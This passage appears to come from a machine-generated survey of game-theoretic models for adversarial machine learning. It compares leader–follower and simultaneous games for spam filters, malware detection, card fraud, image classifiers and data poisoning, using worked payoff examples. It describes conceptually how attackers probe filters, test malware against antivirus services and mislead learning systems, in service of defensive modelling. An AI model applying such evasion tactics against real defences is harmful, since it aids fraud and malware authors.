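The mixture was less accurate at every level, so its only advantage is lower costs. But a provider probably would not save anything, because the three networks have the same structure and should cost about the same to run once trained. The selection was also imperfect. Against reviews with one replaced character, the network trained for that attack made only 24% of the decisions, the smallest share of the three.

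Dasgupta and colleagues also found that the learner's beliefs came within 5% of the true mix of attacks after about six trials. But the simulated attacker chose its attacks with fixed probabilities, so the learner was estimating a constant. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might choose poor attacks for a while to mislead the learner.

### Followers who feign other payoffs

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how much a follower can gain by misleading a leader who is learning its payoffs. In a version of their example, the leader picks the row and the follower the column, with the leader's payoff first:

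| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The leader gains only when it plays top and the follower plays left. If the leader plays top with probability x, the follower expects 1 − x from left and 0.1 from right. The leader therefore plays top 90% of the time, which is just low enough to keep the follower on the left. On average, the leader gets 0.9 and the follower gets 0.1.

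Now suppose the follower behaves as if right were worth 0.99. It plays right whenever the leader plays top more than 1% of the time. A leader who learns from these responses lowers that probability to 1%. The follower then plays left and gets a true payoff of 0.99, while the leader gets 0.01.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does. If the leader makes the commitment the follower wants, the follower plays its part of the desired outcome. It responds to every other commitment with whatever is worst for the leader. The leader might notice that no fixed payoffs could produce such responses, but Birmpas and colleagues also show that the follower can always efficiently compute a consistent set of false payoffs that leads to the same outcome.

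The same idea works in the filter game with v = 1. The attacker could send 1/2 when the filter is off and flood the filter at any other strictness. The learner then loses 1/2 by switching the filter off, the same as by blocking everything, and no other strictness gives a smaller loss. Sending slightly less than 1/2 removes the tie. The attacker's profit is 3/8, compared with 1/18 when it responds honestly to a leader.

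A more modest deception can help both sides. Suppose the learner assumes that the volume is always v(1 − d) and estimates v. The attacker does best to behave as if v were 1/3. The learner then sets a strictness of 2/5, and the attacker sends 1/5 and earns a profit of 0.1. The learner's cost falls from 0.333 to 0.2, because the attacker can only appear to gain little from spam by sending little of it. A learner that makes narrow assumptions about what attackers might want therefore leaves them less room for harmful deception, provided the assumptions are roughly right.

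Birmpas and colleagues mention a countermeasure from earlier work, in which the leader commits in advance to a different strategy for each set of payoffs the follower might report. This can make some lies unprofitable. They expect the best such plan to be very hard to compute when the follower can report any payoffs it likes.

### Responding slowly to a patient follower

Feigning lowers the attacker's payoff while the learner is still experimenting. An attacker that floods a filter of strictness 2/3 loses 1/6 in that round, whereas its best response would earn 1/18. It accepts the loss only if it expects the learner to relax the filter soon enough.

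Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this to protect the learner. If the learner ignores each response for D rounds, the follower can't profit from a lie until then. With a discount factor δ and payoffs between 0 and 1, everything from that point on is worth at most

δᴰ/(1 − δ)

to the follower today. A follower who looks ahead won't give up more than this in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below some small number ε, a delay of

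D = H · log(H/ε), with H = 1/(1 − δ),

is enough, rounded up to a whole number. For ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 922 at δ = 0.99. A provider that updates its filter daily would wait ten weeks in the first case and two and a half years in the second.

The follower's responses are then nearly honest, but the learner still has to allow for small lies. In the filter game, the attacker can send up to 0.14 more or less than its best volume while giving up at most 0.01 in profit, because its profit is almost flat near the maximum. In games with thresholds, a nearly indifferent follower can switch to an entirely different action.

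In one of Haghtalab and colleagues' simplest applications, a seller wants to find out what a returning buyer would pay. The buyer's value lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary binary search offers a price of 0.5 and discards half the range after the reply, but a patient buyer with a value of 0.8 might refuse to get lower prices later. The slower method also offers 0.5, but then charges a low, safe price for many rounds before it acts on the reply. This delay is long enough that the buyer won't give up more than 0.25 to mislead the seller. A refusal therefore shows that the value is at most 0.75, and a purchase shows that it is at least 0.25. The seller discards only a quarter of the range each time, but the remaining range still contains the buyer's value.

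The simplest way to add a delay to any learning algorithm is to run D copies in turn, each of which waits for its own feedback. This can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in several games by collecting responses in batches and using the best strategy found so far while they wait. These are their bounds on Stackelberg regret after T rounds, leaving out some logarithmic factors:

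| Game | Bound |
|---|---|
| Defending n targets | n · (log T + H) |
| Pricing for a buyer whose value varies | √T + H |
| Classification with m features | H^¼ · √m · T^¾ |

In the first two games, a more patient follower adds to the regret but doesn't make it grow faster over time. In classification, a more patient follower multiplies the regret, but only by the fourth root of H.

The defender in the first game has to learn how much to protect each target. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm keeps a range for each of these amounts and tries a defence at the centre of the remaining possibilities. When the attacker chooses a target, the best defence must protect that target at least about as much as the defence just tried, so the algorithm raises the lower end of that target's range. The number of trials needed is roughly proportional to n, the number of targets, compared with n³ for the best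 earlier method. The search is faster because the best defence that wastes nothing on unattractive targets also minimises the attacker's best payoff, so the defender can solve one problem instead of a separate one for each target.

Delay protects the learner only from followers who discount the future. It does not protect against the follower in Birmpas and colleagues' model, which keeps up its pretence indefinitely and cares only about the final result of the learning. As δ approaches 1, the required delay grows without limit and can exceed the length of the game. Most of the bounds also require the learner to know δ, although Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement for security games and pricing by running several copies of the learning algorithm with different delays.

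In spam filtering, a provider that waits ten weeks before reacting to a new disguise also lets ten weeks of disguised spam through. In the security and pricing games, by contrast, the follower's payoffs are fixed or come from a fixed distribution, so old responses stay informative. Slow updates to a spam filter make more sense for settings that reflect a sender's lasting incentives, such as the filter's overall strictness, than for the list of words it looks for.

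### Leaving the choices to a learning algorithm

Many firms let software set their prices or bids. This software often minimises external regret, so it accounts poorly for how its choices change those of others. Users can sometimes compensate by giving it false information.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two firms in a Cournot market where the price is 1 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 1/2. Each firm reports a unit cost to its own software, and the two programs then play repeatedly. In this type of game, the average play of any such programs approaches the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs. If both firms report honestly, each sells 1/6 and earns 1/36.

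A firm that reports 3/8 instead makes its software more aggressive. Its sales rise to 1/4, the rival's fall to 1/8, and its true profit rises to 1/32. These are the quantities a Stackelberg leader and follower would choose. The false report serves as a commitment because the software keeps acting on it. But the other firm has the same incentive to misreport. In the equilibrium of reports, both firms claim a cost of 2/5 and sell 1/5, and each earns only 1/50.

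Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that misreporting can help a player who has a dominant action. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium if the player's Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium and the player can misreport freely enough.

In the filter game, a provider could tell its software that wrongly blocked mail matters half as much as it does (k = 1/2 instead of 1). Against an honest attacker, the software would then settle at a strictness of 2/3, the same level the provider would choose as leader. If the attacker also uses such software and can misreport v, the equilibrium reports are k = 1/2 and v = 1/3, which give a strictness of 0.4 and a volume of 0.2. Compared with honest reports, the provider's cost falls from 0.375 to 0.2 and the attacker's profit falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Misreporting therefore hurts only the attacker here, whereas it hurts both firms in the Cournot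 market.

A learning algorithm can also let an opponent lead. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) studies Bertrand pricing in which one seller deploys an algorithm with vanishing external regret and the other then sets prices to earn as much as possible against it. Prices can end up near the monopoly level even though neither seller threatens to punish the other.

Suppose, for example, that two sellers have no production costs, and that one buyer arrives each round, will pay up to 1, and takes the lower price. Ordinary Bertrand competition would drive the price to 0. But suppose the second seller draws its price at random each round, charging more than p with probability 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1, and exactly 1 with probability 0.37. The algorithm then earns about 0.37 from any price in that range, since a lower price wins more buyers but brings in less from each. If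 the second seller changes the odds slightly, a price just below 1 becomes the most profitable, and the algorithm learns to charge it. Each seller then earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

The second seller's prices don't depend on anything the algorithm does, so they can't serve as a threat. The algorithm only responds as well as it can to the prices it faces. Its owner moved first by deploying it, but became the follower in setting prices, because the second seller could choose a pricing pattern and rely on the algorithm to adapt.

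A patient attacker is in the same position against a provider that runs this kind of algorithm. If the attacker holds its volume at 1/3, the filter settles at a strictness of 1/3. This is the outcome when the attacker leads, and both sides prefer it to the Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could gain nothing this way, because vanishing external regret keeps the learner's long-run average loss from exceeding the min-max value.

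## Choosing a model for a given setting

Surveys disagree about which game suits adversarial learning. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that most research makes the learner the leader. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) recommends leader–follower models for planning defences and allocating resources, but lists adversarial learning as a subject for simultaneous games. Leader–follower models suit filters that anyone can download, because attackers can study the filter before they act, while simultaneous games suit fraud detectors that outsiders never see.

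Dasgupta and Collins give two reasons why the learner leads: it usually publishes its classifier, and it doesn't know that an adversary is present. The first reason doesn't hold for email providers or credit card companies, which keep the details of their defences secret. The second counts against the model, because a Stackelberg leader chooses its filter with the attacker's reply in mind, which a learner who doesn't suspect an attacker can't do.

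### Six questions about a deployment

1. Who can see the other side's choice before acting? If attackers can study the finished model, the learner leads. If the learner fits its model after the attacker's data arrive, the attacker leads. If neither side can see the other's choice, the game is simultaneous.
2. How exactly can they see it? An attacker may have a full copy of the model, a few hundred test results, or only a general idea of how such models work. If the learner randomises, it also matters whether the attacker can find out which model the learner drew.
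3. Who can revise sooner? If one side adjusts many times while the other's choice stands, the slower side is in effect the leader.
4. Does either side care about later rounds? An attacker who expects to return may hold back now or try to mislead the learner, and a one-shot model misses both.
5. Do several learners affect one another? They may face the same attack, compete for customers, or both.
6. Does the learner know what the attacker wants, and are their interests opposed? A learner who doesn't know needs a prior or has to learn from the attacker's responses. If their interests are exactly opposed and both sides can randomise in secret, the order of moves usually makes no difference to the expected loss.

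The answers can differ for different parts of one system. In a typical network intrusion Brückner describes, the attacker first scans ports and checks which software versions are running. These checks reveal some of the defender's choices, but not what its detection system will flag. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies games in which an attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others. Roughly, the defender commits first to the visible part and chooses the rest at the same time as the attacker acts.

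### Three ways to run a spam filter

Brückner assigns a different order of moves to each of three kinds of spam filtering. A provider that filters its own customers' outgoing mail plays a simultaneous game. A sender who ignores the filter is likely to lose the account, so senders have to guess what the filter will block before they send anything. The provider also has to guess what they will send, because if it lets spam out, other email providers may block its server before it has time to correct the filter.

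This reasoning works for a sender with one account. A spammer with a hundred stolen accounts can sacrifice five of them to find out what the filter blocks, then send the campaign from the rest. The provider is then the leader, unless it changes the filter between the test and the campaign. The right model therefore depends on how much a new account costs. The threat of a blocked server also comes from other learners, which Brückner's two-player game leaves out. The provider can include this threat in the loss it assigns to missed spam, as long as the other providers don't change their rules in response to its filter.

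Brückner makes the learner the leader when a security company regularly releases a filter for people to run on their own machines. Senders can adapt their mail to each version until the next comes out. This assumption is easy to defend, since a spammer can install the same software and test any number of messages without the company noticing. It becomes less accurate if the program downloads new rules every hour or checks each message with the company's server, because the spammer's copy is then out of date or incomplete.

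A provider that filters incoming mail on its server can see many new messages before it fits its filter, although users report spam late or not at all. Brückner therefore has the attacker move first. But he also assumes that spammers wrote these messages in response to an earlier filter, so the attacker's first move against the next filter is also a response to the last one.

Whether the provider leads or follows depends on when it refits its spam filter. If it fits a new filter overnight, before customers read their mail, it follows the spammer. If it classifies each message on arrival with last week's filter, it leads, and a spammer can test that filter by opening a mailbox with the provider and sending messages to it.

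Brückner's experiments can't settle which order is right for which deployment, because he didn't vary what the spammers could observe.

### Malware and card fraud

Malware authors can learn a good deal about defences before they act. In May 2025, US and Dutch authorities seized and closed several sites used to test malware against real antivirus tools, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. One of them, AVCheck, was among the most widely used services of its kind, according to a Dutch police statement quoted in INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*. Criminals would disguise a program, test whether antivirus products recognised it, and release it only once they didn't. They could run these tests without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck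 site used to test malware*, so antivirus companies couldn't count on noticing.

An antivirus company is a Stackelberg leader whose opponent sees its verdicts but not the model behind them. The game also has several learners, because malware authors test one program against many products. Closing a testing site makes observation harder, but INCIBE mentions other services like AVCheck, so companies shouldn't assume that attackers can no longer test.

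A company that draws its antivirus tools at random, as MacQueen and colleagues recommend, is a leader because it chooses the probabilities once and keeps drawing from them. A testing site can show an attacker which tools recognise a file, but not which tools the company will run that day or the probabilities it uses to choose them. A criminal who attacks a company only once has little chance to estimate those probabilities, so assuming that attackers know them is cautious.

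The order of moves reverses once the malware is in circulation. Its author can't change the copies already released, while antivirus companies can analyse them and update their products. An author who wants the program to work for months has to anticipate that response.

Card thieves usually see less of the fraud detector, so a simultaneous game is a reasonable starting point. But a declined payment still reveals something about the detector, and a thief with many stolen card numbers can use some of them to test it.

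The order of moves matters less for card fraud than for spam, because the two sides' interests are closer to opposite. If a bank has to reimburse its customers, the thief's gain is the bank's loss. The bank can then use the same randomised strategy whether or not the thief knows its probabilities, as in the fraud-detection games of Roussillon and Loiseau. If stolen goods sell at a discount and the thief keeps only a fixed fraction of the bank's loss, say 40%, the strategy stays the same because the same attacks remain the most profitable. This argument weakens if some frauds take much more time or carry a greater risk of arrest than others, because these differences affect the thief's choice without helping the bank.

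### Published models and models behind an interface

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) groups attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker can observe. An attacker who has the model's weights, or can send it inputs and see the outputs, can react to the defender's choice, so the paper treats the defender as the leader. An attacker with neither kind of access can build adversarial examples against a surrogate, a similar model of their own, and hope that these examples also fool the target. The paper treats these transfer attacks as simultaneous-move games.

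A developer who publishes a model's weights is the clearest case of a learner who leads. The attacker can search for the best perturbation on its own computer, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Published weights are an exception to Fenaux and colleagues' argument that attacks with full access are unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their weights. Full access is more doubtful when a company retrains a published model on its own data or puts a separate filter in front of it, because the attacker then knows the original model but not the whole system.

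If a model is available only through an interface, the attacker has to learn from its outputs. Dasgupta and Collins describe an algorithm by Lowd and Meek that does this for simple spam filters. With a few thousand queries, it found disguises whose cost to the attacker was at most 17% above the minimum. Fenaux and colleagues expect limits on the number of queries to stop most such attacks. A provider can also watch the queries and change its model in response, which an antivirus company can't do when criminals test its product elsewhere. The learner-led game therefore fits best when attackers can make enough queries, perhaps by using several accounts, before the provider changes its model.

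Fenaux and colleagues also measured how much a transfer attacker gains from knowing one fact about the target: whether it is "defended", meaning that its developers built in protection against adversarial examples. Their study covered nine attacks and 181 models. Attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. These are the target's error rates for one attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

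| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must reveal which model it uses picks a defended one and has an error rate of 36.41%. In the simultaneous equilibrium, it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowers the expected error rate to 36.07%. Revealing the choice increased errors in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by up to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

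Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but the defender in their leader–follower game can't commit to probabilities. Because the game is zero-sum, a defender who announced that it used an undefended model 21.5% of the time, but hid which model it drew each time, would still have an expected error rate of 36.07%. The extra errors come from revealing which kind of model is in use, since disclosing only the probabilities would add none.

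### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the learner can be the leader even though the attacker alters the data before training. A learner who doesn't suspect tampering applies its usual training method, which isn't necessarily a best response to the altered data. If the attacker knows or can guess that method, the learner has in effect committed to it in advance, and the attacker responds to it.

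A learner who inspects the data for tampering and then decides how to train is a follower, so the attacker has to predict both the inspection and the training. A developer who announces its inspection rules before the attack is the leader with respect to those rules, even if it fits the model after the attacker acts.

### What the wrong model costs

The filter game shows how much a learner can lose by preparing for the wrong order of moves. A learner who expects the attacker to see the filter sets a strictness of 2/3, one who expects a simultaneous game sets 1/2, and one who expects to follow an attacker's volume of 1/3 sets 1/3. The table shows the learner's cost in three situations:

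| Strictness | Attacker sees the filter | Attacker sends 1/2 without seeing it | Attacker has committed to 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 (0.333) | 7/18 (0.389) | 1/3 (0.333) |
| 1/2 | 3/8 (0.375) | 3/8 (0.375) | 7/24 (0.292) |
| 1/3 | 1/2 (0.500) | 7/18 (0.389) | 5/18 (0.278) |

A defender loses the most by expecting to move after the attacker when the attacker actually sees the filter first. The attacker then responds to a strictness of 1/3 by sending 2/3. This could happen to a provider that plans to refit its filter overnight but leaves the old one running for another month.

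A learner loses much less by wrongly expecting the attacker to see the filter than by wrongly expecting the attacker not to see it. If the attacker sends 1/2 without seeing the filter, a strictness of 2/3 increases the learner's loss by only 1/72, or about 0.014, compared with a strictness of 1/2. If the attacker does see the filter, 2/3 reduces the loss by 1/24, or about 0.042. So 2/3 is better than 1/2 if the chance of observation is above 1/4.

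The difference can be much larger in other games. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a leader who plays two actions with equal probability gets 2.5 if the follower sees the probabilities and breaks a tie in the leader's favour. If the follower can't see them and plays its Nash action, the same mixture gives the leader 0.5, less than the 1 it would get from its own Nash action.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr point out in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* that defenders often can't tell whether the attacker can observe their strategy. They propose making this uncertainty part of the game, as in the version of the filter game where the attacker sees the filter's strictness only with some probability. The defender's best strategy may then differ from both the Stackelberg and the Nash strategy. But if a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium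 strategy whatever the probability of observation, so the defender doesn't need to estimate that probability.

### Should the learner assume an informed attacker?

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) argues for assuming that attackers know the defender's strategy. It acknowledges that surveillance probably wouldn't reveal the exact probabilities, but considers it riskier to rely on an attacker's limits, because the defence could fail badly if the attacker didn't have them. An attacker might also work out the strategy by running the defender's own algorithm. The assumption is also simple to state, since the defender doesn't have to estimate what each attacker knows.

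Brückner and colleagues call the fully informed attacker "usually a pessimistic approximation" because companies don't disclose their defences in full. They also object to assuming that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* rejects that assumption too, since an attacker may care more about damaging infrastructure while the defender cares more about civilian casualties. A model can therefore assume a fully informed attacker without assuming that it wants to do as much harm as possible.

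In the filter game, assuming the worst about the attacker's goals raises the learner's loss far more than assuming the worst about its knowledge. A learner who prepares for an attacker that wants to do maximum harm expects full volume and blocks everything. It then loses 1/2 whether or not the real attacker sees the filter, compared with 1/3 or 7/18 for a learner who assumes a well-informed attacker that wants profit.

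Defences can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, undefended models labelled 94.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly on average, and defended models 87.7%. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. The groups contain different networks, so the defences may not explain the whole gap.

Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. The strongest transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 raised the average error rate from 6.0% to 98.4% for undefended models and from 12.3% to 29.5% for defended ones. If all errors are equally bad, the defended models make fewer errors overall once attackers alter more than about 8% of the images. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 11%. Both thresholds are lower if errors caused by attackers do more damage than ordinary ones.

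Underestimating attackers can make a defence look better than it is. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates. The best attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one.

Assuming an informed attacker is easier to justify in testing than in training, because testing takes extra work but leaves the model unchanged, while training against such an attacker can make the model worse for ordinary users. A learner who trains for a less informed attacker should have a specific reason to think that attackers can't observe more, such as the cost of a new account or a strict limit on queries.

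| Setting | Order of moves | Information | Suitable model | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing spam | neither side sees the other's choice first | testing the filter can cost a sender its account | simultaneous game | spammers with many accounts can test |
| Spam filter on users' machines | learner, then attacker | attacker can get a copy | learner-led Stackelberg game | frequent updates or checks on a server |
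| Incoming spam on a server | attacker, then learner, if the provider refits before delivery | learner sees new mail without labels | attacker-led game, with a correction for changed data | an old filter makes the provider the leader |
| Malware detection | learner, then attacker; reversed after release | attacker sees test verdicts but not a company's random draw | learner-led game with randomisation | attackers may not know the probabilities |
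| Card fraud | mostly simultaneous | thief sees approved and declined payments | simultaneous game with uncertain payoffs | thieves with many cards can test |
| Published weights | learner, then attacker | attacker has the full published model | learner-led Stackelberg game | the system in use may differ from the published model |
| Model behind an interface | learner, then attacker, if the model stays fixed | attacker sees outputs for a limited number of queries | learner-led game with partial observation | query limits and quick changes to the model |
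| Data poisoning | attacker, then learner | learner sees the data but may not notice the tampering | attacker-led game | a predictable training method makes the learner the leader |
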